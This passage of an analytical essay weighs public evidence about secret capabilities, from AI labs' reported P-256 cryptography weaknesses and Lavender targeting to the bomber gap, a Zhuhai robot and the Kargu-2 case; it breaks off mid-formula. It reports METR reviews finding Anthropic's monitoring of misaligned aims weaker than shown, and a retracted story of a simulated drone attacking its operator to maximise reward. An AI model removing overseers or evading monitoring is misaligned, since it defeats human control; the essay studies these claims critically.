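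It is much less clear how practical an attack would be. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), the newest account, from 6 December, reports that the companies have not cracked encryption but think they plausibly could with enough computing power. This is consistent with Schneier's "broken", because cryptographers use the word for any attack that does meaningfully better than the design allows, even one that needs more computing power than anyone has. P-256 should offer 128 bits of security, and each bit lost halves the attacker's work. At 100 bits an attack would still be impractical, but at 80 a rich state could probably carry one out. If VandeHei's sources are right, the true figure is probably nearer 80. Whitehouse's remark that the threat would remain "the domain of national security" and not of criminals also suggests this.

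VandeHei dates the private talks between the companies and the government to the summer, so the secret lasted roughly three to five months. He also lists Google, "to a lesser extent", among the companies that reported progress. The Trump administration asked the labs to pause this research, and VandeHei could not establish whether all of them did. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), an AFP story, interprets the joint statement as a sign that both companies are continuing the research.

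Outsiders can't tell whether the two labs found the same weakness. They also can't tell whether a model did most of the work or helped a skilled mathematician, which matters most for judging what the unreleased models can do. According to the joint statement, "researchers" found the weaknesses "while testing unreleased models", which fits either case. There is also no public evidence on whether a Chinese lab has made the same discovery. Two American labs got there separately within months, so a third lab could probably do it too.

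### Whether the NSA already knew

The blogger Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, suspects that the NSA found the weakness long ago. His main evidence is the 2015 list, in which the agency dropped P-256, restored RSA after having treated it as outdated, and required a much larger safety margin from elliptic curves than from RSA. That year it also advised suppliers who had not yet moved to elliptic curves not to spend much on doing so. The official reason was the approach of quantum computers, but Wang points out that these would threaten RSA as well.

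Suppose, with invented numbers, that the NSA had a 90 per cent chance of dropping the curve if it knew of a weakness by 2015, and a 30 per cent chance of dropping it out of general caution if it knew of none. The likelihood ratio is then 3, so someone who began by giving Wang's theory a 10 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 9, should move to 3 to 9, which is 25 per cent. The different treatment of RSA justifies going somewhat higher. Whitehouse's word "new" is only weak evidence against the theory, since the NSA might not tell even a close partner about a weakness.

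Wang also cites the NSA's long opposition to "hybrid" schemes, which combine a post-quantum algorithm with an elliptic curve. Some critics had taken this as a sign that the agency knew of a flaw in the post-quantum algorithm. Wang thinks it knew of a flaw in the curves and saw no point in keeping them. Valsorda notes that the NSA now accepts hybrids to save time, and finds it more credible that the agency wanted simpler systems, as it had said. Since people have used the same public position to support three different accounts of what the NSA secretly knew, it is weak evidence for any of them.

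### Two secrets from the 1970s

Governments and companies have kept mathematical discoveries secret before, and for much longer. Public-key encryption lets people who have never met exchange secret messages, because the key that locks a message can be public while the key that opens it stays private. By the usual dates, James Ellis of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, showed in 1970 that this was possible, and his colleague Clifford Cocks found a workable method in 1973. In the United States, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea in 1976, and three researchers at MIT developed RSA, essentially Cocks's method, in 1977. GCHQ disclosed its earlier work in December 1997.

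GCHQ's lead over the academics was about six years for the idea and four for the method. The public did not learn of this lead until 27 years after GCHQ had the idea and 24 years after it had the method. During that time outsiders had almost nothing to notice. Cocks is said to have worked out the method in an evening, and GCHQ did not use it at the time, so there was no device to take apart. Diffie heard rumours and went to see Ellis in the early 1980s, but came away without a confirmation that he could publish.

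IBM and the NSA kept differential cryptanalysis, a general technique for attacking ciphers, secret for years before academics published it. IBM designed the cipher that the US government adopted in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard. Don Coppersmith, one of the designers, wrote in 1994 that the team had known the technique by 1974 and had kept quiet after talking to the NSA, which knew it too. Two Israeli academics, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, published it in 1990. IBM's lead was about 16 years, and the NSA's was at least that long.

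Here outsiders did have a trace, because the cipher was public. It contained tables of numbers whose design IBM and the NSA refused to explain, and critics suspected the agency of planting a weakness in them. The designers had chosen the tables to withstand the secret technique. The critics were right that the government was hiding something but wrong about what it was. They had a better case against the key, which was too short. The evidence improved in 1990, when Biham and Shamir, who had discovered the technique independently, found that the standard resisted it much better than similar ciphers did. A careful reader could have concluded then that the designers had known about the technique, four years before Coppersmith confirmed it.

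Outsiders suspected the NSA again over the elliptic curves that the US standards agency published in 2000, including P-256, because the NSA had supplied the starting numbers. The suspicion was reasonable because the NSA did plant a backdoor in a different standard, a random number generator. In October 2026, after a result by researchers at Anthropic, *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* (Cook, 2026) declared the curves cleared. Within seven weeks P-256 was under suspicion again, this time of having a natural weakness rather than a planted one.

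The two cases from the 1970s differ in whether anyone acted on the secret in public. IBM built its knowledge into a cipher that anyone could examine, while GCHQ kept its own in a file. Defenders usually have to act publicly, by changing a standard or replacing certificates, as the browser makers are doing now. An agency that uses a weakness to read other people's messages has a strong reason to change nothing. Outsiders are therefore more likely to detect secret knowledge that a government uses for protection than knowledge it uses for spying.

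### People, spending and computing power

Secret programmes still need people, money and computers, and these often give them away. *Mechanisms* predicts that whistleblower programmes and interviews will work well, and in late 2026 it was certainly people who revealed the secret. Chen's instruction to OpenAI's staff reached the press before any government had spoken, and the secret lasted only months, whereas GCHQ's had lasted 27 years.

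But the leak contained an instruction to staff, not the mathematics. As Soghoian understands it, the experts who know the details have promised secrecy and would lose access to the biggest event in their field if they talked. Leaks from a commercial lab, whose employees talk to reporters, are also a poor guide to leaks from an intelligence agency.

Spending and staff numbers are weaker evidence of secret abilities than they seem. The NSA claims to employ more mathematicians than any other American employer, and tens of thousands of people work at its headquarters. These figures would look the same whether its codebreakers had made a great discovery last year or none since the 1970s. They are evidence that the NSA is trying to make discoveries, but their likelihood ratio for any particular discovery is close to 1. Soghoian points out that the last American codebreaking successes with a detailed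 public record date from the Second World War, and that even the documents leaked by Edward Snowden contained very little on the subject.

Computing power is the strongest part of the reply. If VandeHei is right, finding the weakness took little computing power but exploiting it would take a lot, so an attacker might need a very large cluster, which is hard to hide. Outsiders would see the cluster but not know its purpose, because codebreaking and AI training can both keep the same chips busy for weeks.

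A state that trains a frontier model from scratch needs enough buildings, chips and power that outsiders have a fair chance of noticing. The Pentagon doesn't have to do this, because companies have already trained the models in commercial data centres and its secret work can start from a copy.

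## How reporting selects the facts that become public

If a programme leaves no physical trace, outsiders learn about it only when somebody talks and somebody else publishes. Both choose what to pass on, and their choices favour some kinds of secret work over others. A simple formula shows how large this selection bias can get.

### How fourteen accurate stories can mislead

Suppose a government runs 100 secret AI projects, 20 for targeting and 80 for logistics. If half of the targeting projects but only 5 per cent of the logistics projects become known, the public hears of 10 targeting projects and 4 logistics projects. Even if every news story is accurate, targeting makes up about 71 per cent of the projects the public knows about but only 20 per cent of the total.

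The general rule uses the detection rate, meaning the share of real cases that reach the public record. With s for a category's true share, d for its detection rate and p for its public share:

p = (s × d) ÷ (the sum of s × d over all categories)

For targeting, s × d is 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10, and for logistics it is 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.04. These add up to 0.14, the detection rate for all the projects together, so targeting accounts for 0.10 / 0.14, or about 71%, of the detected projects.

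For a given set of projects, the publicly known mix depends only on the ratio between the detection rates, which is 10 to 1 here. If reporters doubled both rates, the public would know of 20 targeting projects and 8 logistics projects. Readers would feel better informed but be just as wrong about the mix, because targeting would still make up 71 per cent of the known projects. If both rates were 5 per cent, the public would know of only one targeting project and four logistics projects, but in the right proportions.

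An analyst usually has to work in the other direction, from the public share to the true one. A public share of 71 per cent means a true share of 71 per cent if both kinds of project are equally likely to come out, about 45 per cent if targeting is three times as likely to, and 20 per cent if it is ten times as likely to. The analyst needs at least a rough idea of that ratio, and the news stories themselves don't supply it. (Estimating how many projects are missing altogether is a separate problem.)

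### Five filters

A secret reaches a researcher through several people in turn, so its chance of being detected is the product of the chances that each of them passes it on. If three of them are each twice as likely to pass on a secret about targeting as one about logistics, those three preferences alone make the targeting secret eight times as likely to reach the researcher.

Insiders mostly leak what they object to. Google employees made Project Maven widely known in 2018 because they didn't want to work on it, but few people would risk their careers to expose software that predicts demand for spare parts. As a result, the public record overrepresents weapons, surveillance and carelessness. The effect on estimates of capability is harder to judge, because objectors have reason to stress both how powerful a system is and how often it goes wrong.

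Officials volunteer successes, as they did with Maven, which makes the systems they name look better than they are. They also say nothing about systems that work only while the enemy doesn't know of them, so the rest of the arsenal looks smaller than it is. Apart from this selective disclosure, some official statements are deliberately false.

Reporters can publish only what they can confirm, and a system with thousands of users and several contractors is easier to confirm than one that 30 people run in a single building. Reporting therefore favours large, old and widely shared systems over small and new ones. Fear and distance also skew reporting. ACLED, a project that records political violence around the world, notes that journalists in Afghanistan avoided subjects such as violence against civilians because militants and state forces threatened them. News from the remotest regions came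 only through the warring parties.

Editors then pick the most striking version, which tends to be the one with the largest number or the most autonomous machine. This skews the public record towards extremes and makes systems look more autonomous than they are.

Finally, researchers study what they can read. Anyone in the field can read a Pentagon contract, but only a few analysts can read a notice in Korean or Farsi. American programmes and their failures therefore look larger than those of other countries. Machine translation is reducing this bias, as CSET's study of Chinese requests for proposals showed.

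### Checking the press against leaked military logs

Without the classified lists of AI projects, nobody outside government can measure these filters for secret AI, but researchers have measured them for deaths in war. In 2010 WikiLeaks published the US military's internal logs from Iraq and Afghanistan, and several teams compared them with existing databases built from news reports.

*WikiLeaks and Iraq Body Count* (Carpenter, Fuller and Roberts, 2013) compared a random sample of 2,500 fatal incidents from the Iraq logs with the records of Iraq Body Count, a group that tallies civilian deaths from press, government and other public sources. Each possible match was scored from 0 (no match) to 3 (almost certainly the same incident). Only 23.8 per cent of the incidents had a likely match.

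Iraq Body Count included 94.1 per cent of the incidents that killed 20 or more people but 17.4 per cent of those that killed one. Incidents in less violent areas were also more likely to appear, presumably because killings there were more newsworthy. Because large incidents accounted for so many of the deaths, Iraq Body Count covered about 46 per cent of the deaths in the sample, nearly twice the share of incidents it included.

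If, in an invented example, 90 of every 100 fatal incidents are single killings and 10 are massacres of 20 or more people, those two detection rates make massacres about 38 per cent of the incidents in the public record. A reader of the news would conclude that bombs caused most of the deaths in a war where most incidents were individual murders.

Estimates differ on how many of the civilian deaths in the Iraq War Logs the press had missed. Iraq Body Count's *Iraq War Logs* (2010) estimated that it hadn't known of about 15,000 of the roughly 66,000 civilian deaths in the logs, or 23 per cent. The match rate from Carpenter and colleagues implies that about 54 per cent were new, or some 35,000. Neither side was neutral, since Iraq Body Count was checking its own work and Carpenter's co-author Les Roberts had co-written surveys that put Iraq's death toll far above Iraq Body Count's figure.

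Most of the gap probably comes from the difficulty of matching records. Few of them name the victims, so a researcher has to decide whether a man shot in Baghdad on Tuesday in one list is the man shot in Baghdad on Tuesday in the other. *Revisiting the analysis of event size bias in the Iraq Body Count*, by the human rights statisticians at HRDAG, corrects results the group published earlier and warns of errors both ways, with some matches missed and some different deaths treated as one. Both sides agree about which deaths the press misses, though. Iraq Body Count also found that most of the new deaths came from incidents that killed one to three people.

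Nils Weidmann's *The higher the better?* (2013) makes a similar comparison for Afghanistan. Earlier researchers had found that ACLED's news-based data and the leaked log agreed well on which months and which provinces were most violent. Weidmann checked whether they agreed on time and place together. He kept only deadly clashes between insurgents and government or coalition troops in 2008 and 2009, which left 3,559 incidents in the log and 2,568 in ACLED. He then divided the country into areas and the two years into periods, coarse ones first, and noted whether each source had at least one incident in each combination of area and period.

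| Area and period | Correlation between the sources | Share of the military's cases that ACLED also had |
|---|---|---|
| Province, one month | 0.68 | 85% |
| District, one week | 0.29 | about 27% |
| Square of about 20 km, three days | 0.15 | about 13% |

The first share comes directly from Weidmann's counts, and the other two follow from his correlations and from how often each source recorded violence. Even the 85 per cent overstates the agreement between ACLED and the military's records, because ACLED recorded violence in 59 per cent of all province-months and so would have matched about 59 per cent of the military's cases by chance.

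Some of the disagreement over small squares arises because reporters name the nearest town while troops read their position off a GPS receiver. This explains much less of the disagreement over districts, which news reports usually name. The military's log also has no deadly clash in about six in ten of the district-weeks in which ACLED recorded one, so even a complete leak of a secret archive would not be a complete record of what happened.

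For AI, this suggests that the press can get the broad picture right well before the details. Reporting can establish that a country's army used AI to choose targets in a given year, but it is much less reliable on which unit used which version in which month. Similar totals in two sources also don't show that both recorded the same events.

Mobile phone coverage can make a district seem more violent than others even when it isn't, because reporters hear about attacks by phone. *A Closer Look at Reporting Bias in Conflict Event Data* (Weidmann, 2016) compared media-based reports with military ones and found that at least part of the apparent effect of phone coverage on violence in news data came from the reporting. Comparisons between countries are open to the same mistake. The United States has budget hearings, freedom-of-information lawsuits and contractors who talk about their work, so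 it would appear to have more military AI than a closed state with the same number of projects.

Selective reporting of violence extends beyond Afghanistan and Iraq. Shaver's *News Media Reporting Patterns and our Biased Understanding of Global Unrest* compared news-based data with official records from those two countries, the Philippines, South Africa and Syria. Under-reporting varied with the intensity of the violence, the weapon, the target and who was responsible. News-based data also failed to reproduce results from leading economics research.

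The press missed single murders in Baghdad mostly because nobody went to look, whereas governments hide AI programmes on purpose and work hardest to hide the ones that matter most to them. A large programme, like a large bombing, has more witnesses, but it may also be better guarded. The link between size and publicity is therefore probably weaker for secret AI programmes than it was for killings in Iraq.

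### Lavender and the Gospel

Israel's army has used at least two AI systems to find targets in Gaza, and they became public by different routes. One, the Gospel, picks out dozens of buildings and other structures a day, according to Common Dreams' summary of the reporting. The army spoke openly about this. Aviv Kochavi, its former chief of staff, said in 2023 that a "target machine" had produced 100 targets a day in the 2021 Gaza war, whereas analysts had previously found about 50 a year.

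The other system, Lavender, marks people. It became known by name on 3 April 2024 through *Lavender* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call. Abraham had interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and had first-hand involvement with the targeting systems. The Guardian published its own account at the same time, but it drew on the same six sources, according to The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*.

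An officer who approved targets would know how long approval took, what the orders were and what the screen showed, but might have only second-hand knowledge of the system's total output or error rate. The three widely quoted figures are therefore not equally reliable.

One officer described spending twenty seconds on each target, mainly to check that it was a man. This first-hand testimony is good evidence that it happened, but little evidence about the average officer.

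Sources told +972 Magazine that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war. The system gave each person a score and commanders chose the cut-off, so the size of the list depended on their decision. At 20 seconds a name, one officer working eight-hour days could have approved all 37,000 in 26 days.

Truthdig's *Israel Using AI to Write Kill Lists in Gaza* repeats +972's statement that the army knew Lavender had an error rate of 10 per cent and used it anyway. The figure apparently came from the army's own check of a few hundred names early in the war. If it checked 300 and found 30 errors, sampling error alone would leave a range of about 7 to 14 per cent. The bigger doubts are about what the checkers counted as an error and whether the rate held after commanders moved the cut-off. If it held across the longest list, Lavender wrongly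 marked 3,700 people.

The army told the Guardian that it does not use AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must examine each target independently. The denial about AI is hard to believe. Within days the Guardian published a video of a 2023 lecture in which a colonel from Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, explained how machine learning had helped to find Hamas members in 2021. Abraham also identified the commander of Unit 8200 as "Brigadier General Y.S.", the pen name on a 2021 book that promoted a machine for generating targets. The existence of such a tool is well established because proud officers and unhappy ones described much the same thing, despite having opposite reasons for talking.

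It is less certain how carelessly officers used it, because those who were satisfied with the checks had little reason to call a reporter, which biases the accounts toward carelessness. If a fifth of the officers approved names without looking, and they were ten times as likely to talk as the rest, they would make up 71 per cent of those who talked, or about four of the six. Six consistent accounts could therefore describe either a common practice or a fairly rare one.

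Selective reporting distorts claims about orders less, because an order applies to everyone and one honest witness is enough to establish it. Abraham's sources said that the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. The New York Times confirmed this from a much wider group of sources in December 2024. After interviewing more than 100 soldiers and officials, it reported an order from the first day of the war that let officers risk up to 20 civilians in a strike.

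In 2025 the Associated Press reported an Israeli intelligence officer's account of a spreadsheet headed "finals" in Arabic. The officer said it had been attached to several people's files as evidence against them, but turned out to be a list of about 1,000 pupils sitting exams. In August the Guardian and its Israeli partners described a classified intelligence database that named more than 47,000 suspected militants. As of May 2025 it listed about 8,900 of them as dead or probably dead, while Gaza's health authorities had counted about 53,000 deaths. The army did not dispute this at first, but later told the Guardian that the figures were wrong.

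The database doesn't measure Lavender's accuracy, but it does help correct a common misreading of the 37,000 figure, which counts people the system marked as suspects and doesn't directly measure deaths. The army recorded killing 8,900 people as militants. Even if all of them had been on Lavender's list, they would make up less than a quarter of it.

The coverage also shows how editors filter the facts. Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), which recommended the investigation, reprinted the passage about the 20-second approvals. Truthdig went further and described AI as "the decider of who lives and who dies". Abraham's sources had described people who approved the machine's choices too quickly, under orders that allowed it, and a later analysis on +972 Magazine's own site argued that human agency was still central. Readers who saw only the headlines would overrate Lavender's autonomy and underrate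 the commanders' role.

### What Anthropic's redactions removed

Sometimes an outsider reads both the secret and public versions and is free to say how they differ. The best recent example involves Anthropic's secrets rather than a state's. No law made the evidence secret, so Anthropic decided what to withhold and could publish the rest whenever it liked.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the danger from the company's own models, and the public version is redacted. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the internal version. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) looked at the risk that models would pursue aims nobody intended. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough. But after seeing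 examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A reader of the public copy would have had little reason to suspect this, since the copy has a long appendix that explains how the monitoring works and lists its limitations. The redactions removed the cases that showed how well the monitoring worked in practice.

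METR's information was also selected, because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal report, which contained what Anthropic's staff had chosen to write down. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions before publication.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Both are reasonable grounds for secrecy, but they cover much of what an outsider would need to judge how dangerous the models are. Honest redactions can therefore bias the public record as much as self-serving ones.

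A second review, in November, had far better access. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI development there was going roughly twice as fast as in earlier years. Their range was about 1.3 to 3 times. METR again agreed, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that the risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

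Anthropic redacted some of the findings that had counted most in METR's judgement of the risk. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said "We redacted a lot" and accepted that this made METR's work harder to check (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). McCandlish argued that showing what drives the speed-up in AI development would help others go faster. METR had secured the right to tell readers whether its conclusions depended on redacted material, so readers know when they cannot see the evidence behind a conclusion, which is rarely the case with state secrets.

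In both reviews, the hidden evidence was more worrying than the public evidence, but two reviews of one company are weak evidence for a general pattern. Companies that invite reviewers may also have less to hide than those that don't, in which case the gap between hidden and public evidence would be wider at other companies.

The November study also quantified one effect of secrecy. Including Anthropic's unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that someone who looked only at the released models could argue that progress had jumped once, with the Mythos model, and otherwise kept its old pace. That argument fails once the unreleased models are included.

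## Staged disclosures, false stories and repeated reports

Honest reporting gives some true facts too much coverage and others too little. Analysts also have to deal with facts arranged to mislead and with false claims. A state may display a real aircraft or robot in a way that makes outsiders overrate it. A speaker may describe an event that never happened, and reporters may quote him accurately. Any claim, sound or not, may also be repeated by so many outlets that it looks like several separate findings.

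### The Moscow fly-past of 1955

American analysts in the early 1950s saw very little of the Soviet air force. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, a history of the period, foreigners glimpsed Soviet weapons mainly on occasions that the government controlled, such as the May Day parade. One new weapon was the M-4, a four-engined jet bomber that Western officers called the Bison.

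At the 1955 Aviation Day show, the Soviet air force apparently flew the same ten Bison bombers past the reviewing stand in different formations, and observers thought they had seen at least 20. Because some aircraft are always under repair, analysts reasonably assumed that the total was up to 40. The ten were probably the only Bisons in existence, which would make that estimate up to four times the actual number.

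In 1954, before the show, American intelligence forecast about 100 Soviet jet heavy bombers by mid-1959. The CIA's *Soviet Gross Capabilities for Attack on the US and Key Overseas Installations* (March 1956) forecast 400 Bisons in service by that date, plus 300 Bears, a slower propeller-driven type. People called the supposed Soviet lead the "bomber gap". The Soviet Union built fewer than 100 Bisons. According to *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, by the former CIA analyst Garthoff, it never had more than 150 heavy bombers of both types in service, plus 50 tankers. The 1954 forecast was therefore about right for jets, while the 1956 forecast, which drew on more evidence, was nearly five times too high for the whole force.

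The fly-past explains only part of that error. The 1956 estimate put the Soviet force at only about 40 Bisons and 35 Bears at the start of that year. To get from 75 aircraft to 700, the agencies had to assume that Soviet leaders wanted a large bomber force and would build one quickly. In the body of the estimate they wrote, "We lack sufficient intelligence to estimate with a confidence that satisfies us", but the summary at the front gives the forecasts of 400 and 300 with no range. By the late 1950s the Soviet leadership had decided to concentrate on missiles instead.

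The analysts could have used a likelihood ratio to weigh the fly-past. If the display was honest, 20 aircraft ruled out a fleet of ten. But suppose, using invented figures, that a country with 40 Bisons had a 50 per cent chance of showing 20 of them, and a country with only ten had a 20 per cent chance of faking the same sight. The ratio is then 50 to 20, or 2.5, which is mild evidence for the larger fleet. With a 20 per cent chance of fakery, the ratio could not exceed 5, however impressive the display.

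The analysts had reason to suspect a staged display. The CIA's *Soviet Aviation Show Off Plans*, a note from mid-June 1955, described a "surprising new policy" of seeking publicity for Soviet aircraft design. Soviet engineers at a trade fair in Toronto had called an American air display "obsolete" and told people to watch for "something new" in Moscow.

The CIA's *The End of the Bomber Gap* recounts how photographs from U-2 spy planes in June and July 1956 disproved the US Air Force's claim that the Soviet Union had almost 100 Bison bombers. The public argument continued because the government could not reveal how it knew. Official forecasts also stayed too high until the end of 1957.

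### A robot soldier at Zhuhai

At the start of December 2026, just before the country's largest air show, in Zhuhai, Chinese state television showed a humanoid robot soldier from Norinco, a state-owned arms maker. According to The Korea Times' *China unveils humanoid military robot ahead of Zhuhai air show* (2026), the robot, in a helmet and armour, crawls, places a dummy demolition charge, then kneels and waves four-legged "robot wolves" forward.

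The film is good evidence that the robot exists and can make these movements, but much weaker evidence that it can act alone. Global Times' *China unveils humanoid robot soldier, showcases human-machine combat integration* describes another scene, in which a reporter puts on a control suit and the robot copies her as she squats and walks. The robot also carries a communications node that links it to the wolves, so the machines don't need to wave at each other, and the gesture was presumably for the camera.

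An army would film its robot soldier crawling and waving whether the robot was autonomous or depended on an operator out of shot, so the film is almost no evidence either way about autonomy. A Norinco spokesman told Global Times that the robot can navigate and patrol by itself, but Norinco is selling the robot. In the same article, the Chinese military commentator Song Zhongping said that, judging from the video, the robot still needs a human to steer it round obstacles. Song's remark deserves more weight because it plays down the robot's abilities even though it appeared in a state-owned newspaper.

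Even that concession may serve a purpose. In Daily Maverick's *China to showcase stealth jets, robot soldiers at its biggest air show* (2026), Song also says China worries that others will turn humanoid robots into lethal weapons, and a modest description of China's own robot fits that position. The article also quotes analysts who see the air show mainly as a signal to deter rivals. Export sales are a less likely motive for this robot, because China announced restrictions on exporting legged robots that same week.

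Public reports leave out several things a foreign army would want to know. The Korea Times could not establish whether any unit has the robot, and nobody has published a production figure. *Chiński robo-żołnierz wygląda jak z filmu. I dowodzi watahą robo-wilków*, a Polish account from Geekweek, notes that the film does not show how the robot would cope with jamming or real combat. Some of what visitors saw at Zhuhai was also openly fictional. *China prezintă costume robotizate de luptă, inspirate din science-fiction* (2026), a Romanian news report, covers the robot together with a powered combat suit from the Nantianmen Project, a Chinese science-fiction franchise, and a hurried reader could easily take both for army equipment.

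Such displays can give early notice of real programmes. China showed the first version of its FH-97 combat drone at Zhuhai in 2021 and a redesigned FH-97A in 2022. UA.News' *China shows apparently full-sized FH-97A drone in Zhuhai* (2026), citing the defence site The War Zone, describes what looks like a full-sized aircraft at this year's show and pictures of it taking off from a runway. The earlier displays therefore gave about four years' notice. The aircraft has Chinese air force markings, though these do not prove that it is in service. It is reasonable to treat a display as fair evidence of what a state is trying to build, but poor evidence of what its forces can already do.

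### Why the motive matters as much as the content

Concealment causes the opposite error to the one in Moscow, where observers counted too many bombers. The United Nations (2021) panel of experts that monitored the arms embargo on Libya found that some ships carrying weapons had stopped unloading during the 90 minutes of daylight each day when commercial satellites could photograph the ports. Others unloaded only at night, or lined the edges of the deck with containers to hide the rest of the cargo. An analyst who counted vehicles in the pictures would have found too few.

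Suppose that outsiders count 20 items in photographs. The true number may be ten if the owner wants to frighten a rival, or 40 if the owner is breaking an embargo. The photographs could be identical in both cases, so the analyst can only choose between the two corrections by working out what the owner wanted people to believe, including who the intended audience was and what the owner would lose if the truth came out. An invitation to the foreign press suggests exaggeration. Attempts at concealment suggest that the true number is higher, and they can also attract attention, as when a wall of containers around a ship's deck gives an inspector a reason to look closer.

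A government can display the weapons meant to deter while hiding the methods that depend on secrecy, so a correction that suits estimates of one kind of system may be wrong for another. American agencies underestimated the Soviet medium bomber force from 1954 to 1957 and overestimated the heavy bomber force from 1955 to 1957. An analyst who had learned from the bomber gap to cut every Soviet figure would have made the medium bomber estimates worse. Motives can also be mixed within a single programme, as they were over Iraq's weapons before 2003.

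The audience also has motives. Campaigners for American air power had been warning of a gap since 1948, according to Arms Control Wonk (2012), and the Air Force, which would get more bombers if people believed in the gap, supplied the forecasts that the other agencies accepted. An analyst whose side benefits from an alarming conclusion should expect colleagues to believe alarming evidence more readily.

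### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish attack drone that can circle over an area and dive onto a target with an explosive charge. In 2021, news stories spread that one had attacked people in Libya without human orders, perhaps the first such attack in history. The stories came from a single paragraph in the same UN report.

In that paragraph the United Nations panel describes the 2020 retreat of forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. It states that their convoys and troops were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by large armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2". In the next sentence it adds that the autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" to an operator.

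The word "or" leaves it unclear which weapon hit whom. "Programmed to" describes what a weapon could do, and the panel does not report an occasion when one did it. It gives no date, place or victim for any attack by a Kargu-2. The panel's next paragraph mentions "significant casualties", but grammatically it is Haftar's air-defence systems that suffered them.

New Scientist reported the paragraph in May 2021, about two months after the report was published, under a headline saying drones "may have" attacked people fully autonomously for the first time. Other outlets dropped the "may" and wrote that a drone had hunted down a person without being told to. The chief executive of STM, the manufacturer, then told Nikkei Asia that the drone cannot select and attack a target unless an operator presses a button.

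That correction came from STM, which had advertised an autonomous mode to customers and had a reason to play the feature down once people connected it with an unlawful killing. Neither the sales material nor the denial is reliable evidence of what happened in Libya.

The panel's own evidence was strongest on the question it had to answer, which was whether states had broken the embargo. The panel listed the Kargu-2 among the weapons that Turkey had sent to Libya. For another armed drone on the list, the Turkish-made Anka, it stated a confidence of more than 80 per cent based on pictures of wreckage. Wreckage can identify a drone, but it usually can't show whether a person or the software chose the target. There is therefore good evidence that Turkey supplied the Kargu-2, and the drone was probably used in the fighting, but it remains unknown whether one ever attacked a person on its own.

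### The drone that "killed" its operator

Reporters strengthened a vague claim in the Libyan case, but in the American case they mostly repeated an official's incorrect statement.

Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023. The society published an account of the event, *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit* (Robinson and Bridgewater, 2023), and Willison (2023) preserved the key passage on his blog. According to that passage, "one simulated test saw an AI-enabled drone" assigned to destroy anti-aircraft missiles, with a human giving final approval. The drone had reportedly learned to value destroying missiles above all, so it attacked the operator who kept refusing permission. Jalopnik's *Colonel "Misspoke", AI Drone Didn't Actually 'Kill' A Human Operator*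 quotes Hamilton as adding that "we trained the system" not to kill the operator, and that it destroyed the communications tower instead.

The story spread widely on 1 June, and its wording became firmer as it spread. The Guardian (2023) wrote of "a virtual test staged by the US military". DroneXL (2023) attributed the story to "official statements". *It looks like the machines are already taking over* (2023), from the American radio station 98.7 The River, called it "this incident", though it explained that its information came from a Twitter user who had taken it from the society's summary.

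A day later, Hamilton told the society that he "mis-spoke" and that the story was a "thought experiment" from outside the military. "We've never run that experiment", he said. In the fullest copy of his statement, in Daily Kos' *AI Drone Operator Frags Its Commanding Officer* (2023), he also said that the Air Force had not tested any armed AI in this way, real or simulated.

The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US colonel causes stir over potential challenges when using generative AI* (2023) reproduces a 3 June news report that traces the confusion to the society's blog post. That seems a little unfair to the society. Hamilton said he had misspoken and did not complain of being misquoted, so the error was probably in the talk itself.

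An official who has embarrassed his employer has an obvious reason to retract his story, so an analyst shouldn't accept every retraction. This one is credible because the story is a standard illustration of a known problem in AI, in which a system rewarded for a result removes anyone who interferes. A lecturer would invent this kind of scenario to explain the problem, so its neat details were never much evidence of a real test.

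Corrections spread less widely than the stories they correct. PC Gamer changed its headline to *Rogue simulated AI drone never turned on its masters after all*, but the page's web address still contains the original headline, in which the drone goes rogue and kills its simulated operator. The Guardian's first version is still in a mailing list archive. An analyst who searches for the case years later can still find the false version without the retraction.

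### Counting origins

Suppose an analyst gives a claim a 10 per cent chance of being true, and each report of it has a likelihood ratio of 3. Each report with independent access to the facts then multiplies the odds by 3.

| Independent origins | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| 1 | 3 to 9 | 25% |
| 2 | 9 to 9 | 50% |
| 3 | 27 to 9 | 75% |
| 4 | 81 to 9 | 90% |
| 5 | 243 to 9 | 96% |

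If five reports all copy one source, the four after the first are equally likely to appear whether the claim is true or false. Each of those four has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the probability stays at 25 per cent.

An analyst who isn't sure whether the reports are independent might be tempted to split the difference between 25 and 96 per cent. That gives far too high a figure. Say that a source reports the claim 60 per cent of the time if it is true and 20 per cent if it is false, which is the ratio of 3. Let c be the chance that four of the outlets simply repeat whatever the fifth one prints. The probability of seeing all five reports is then:

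- if the claim is true, c × 0.6 + (1 − c) × 0.6⁵
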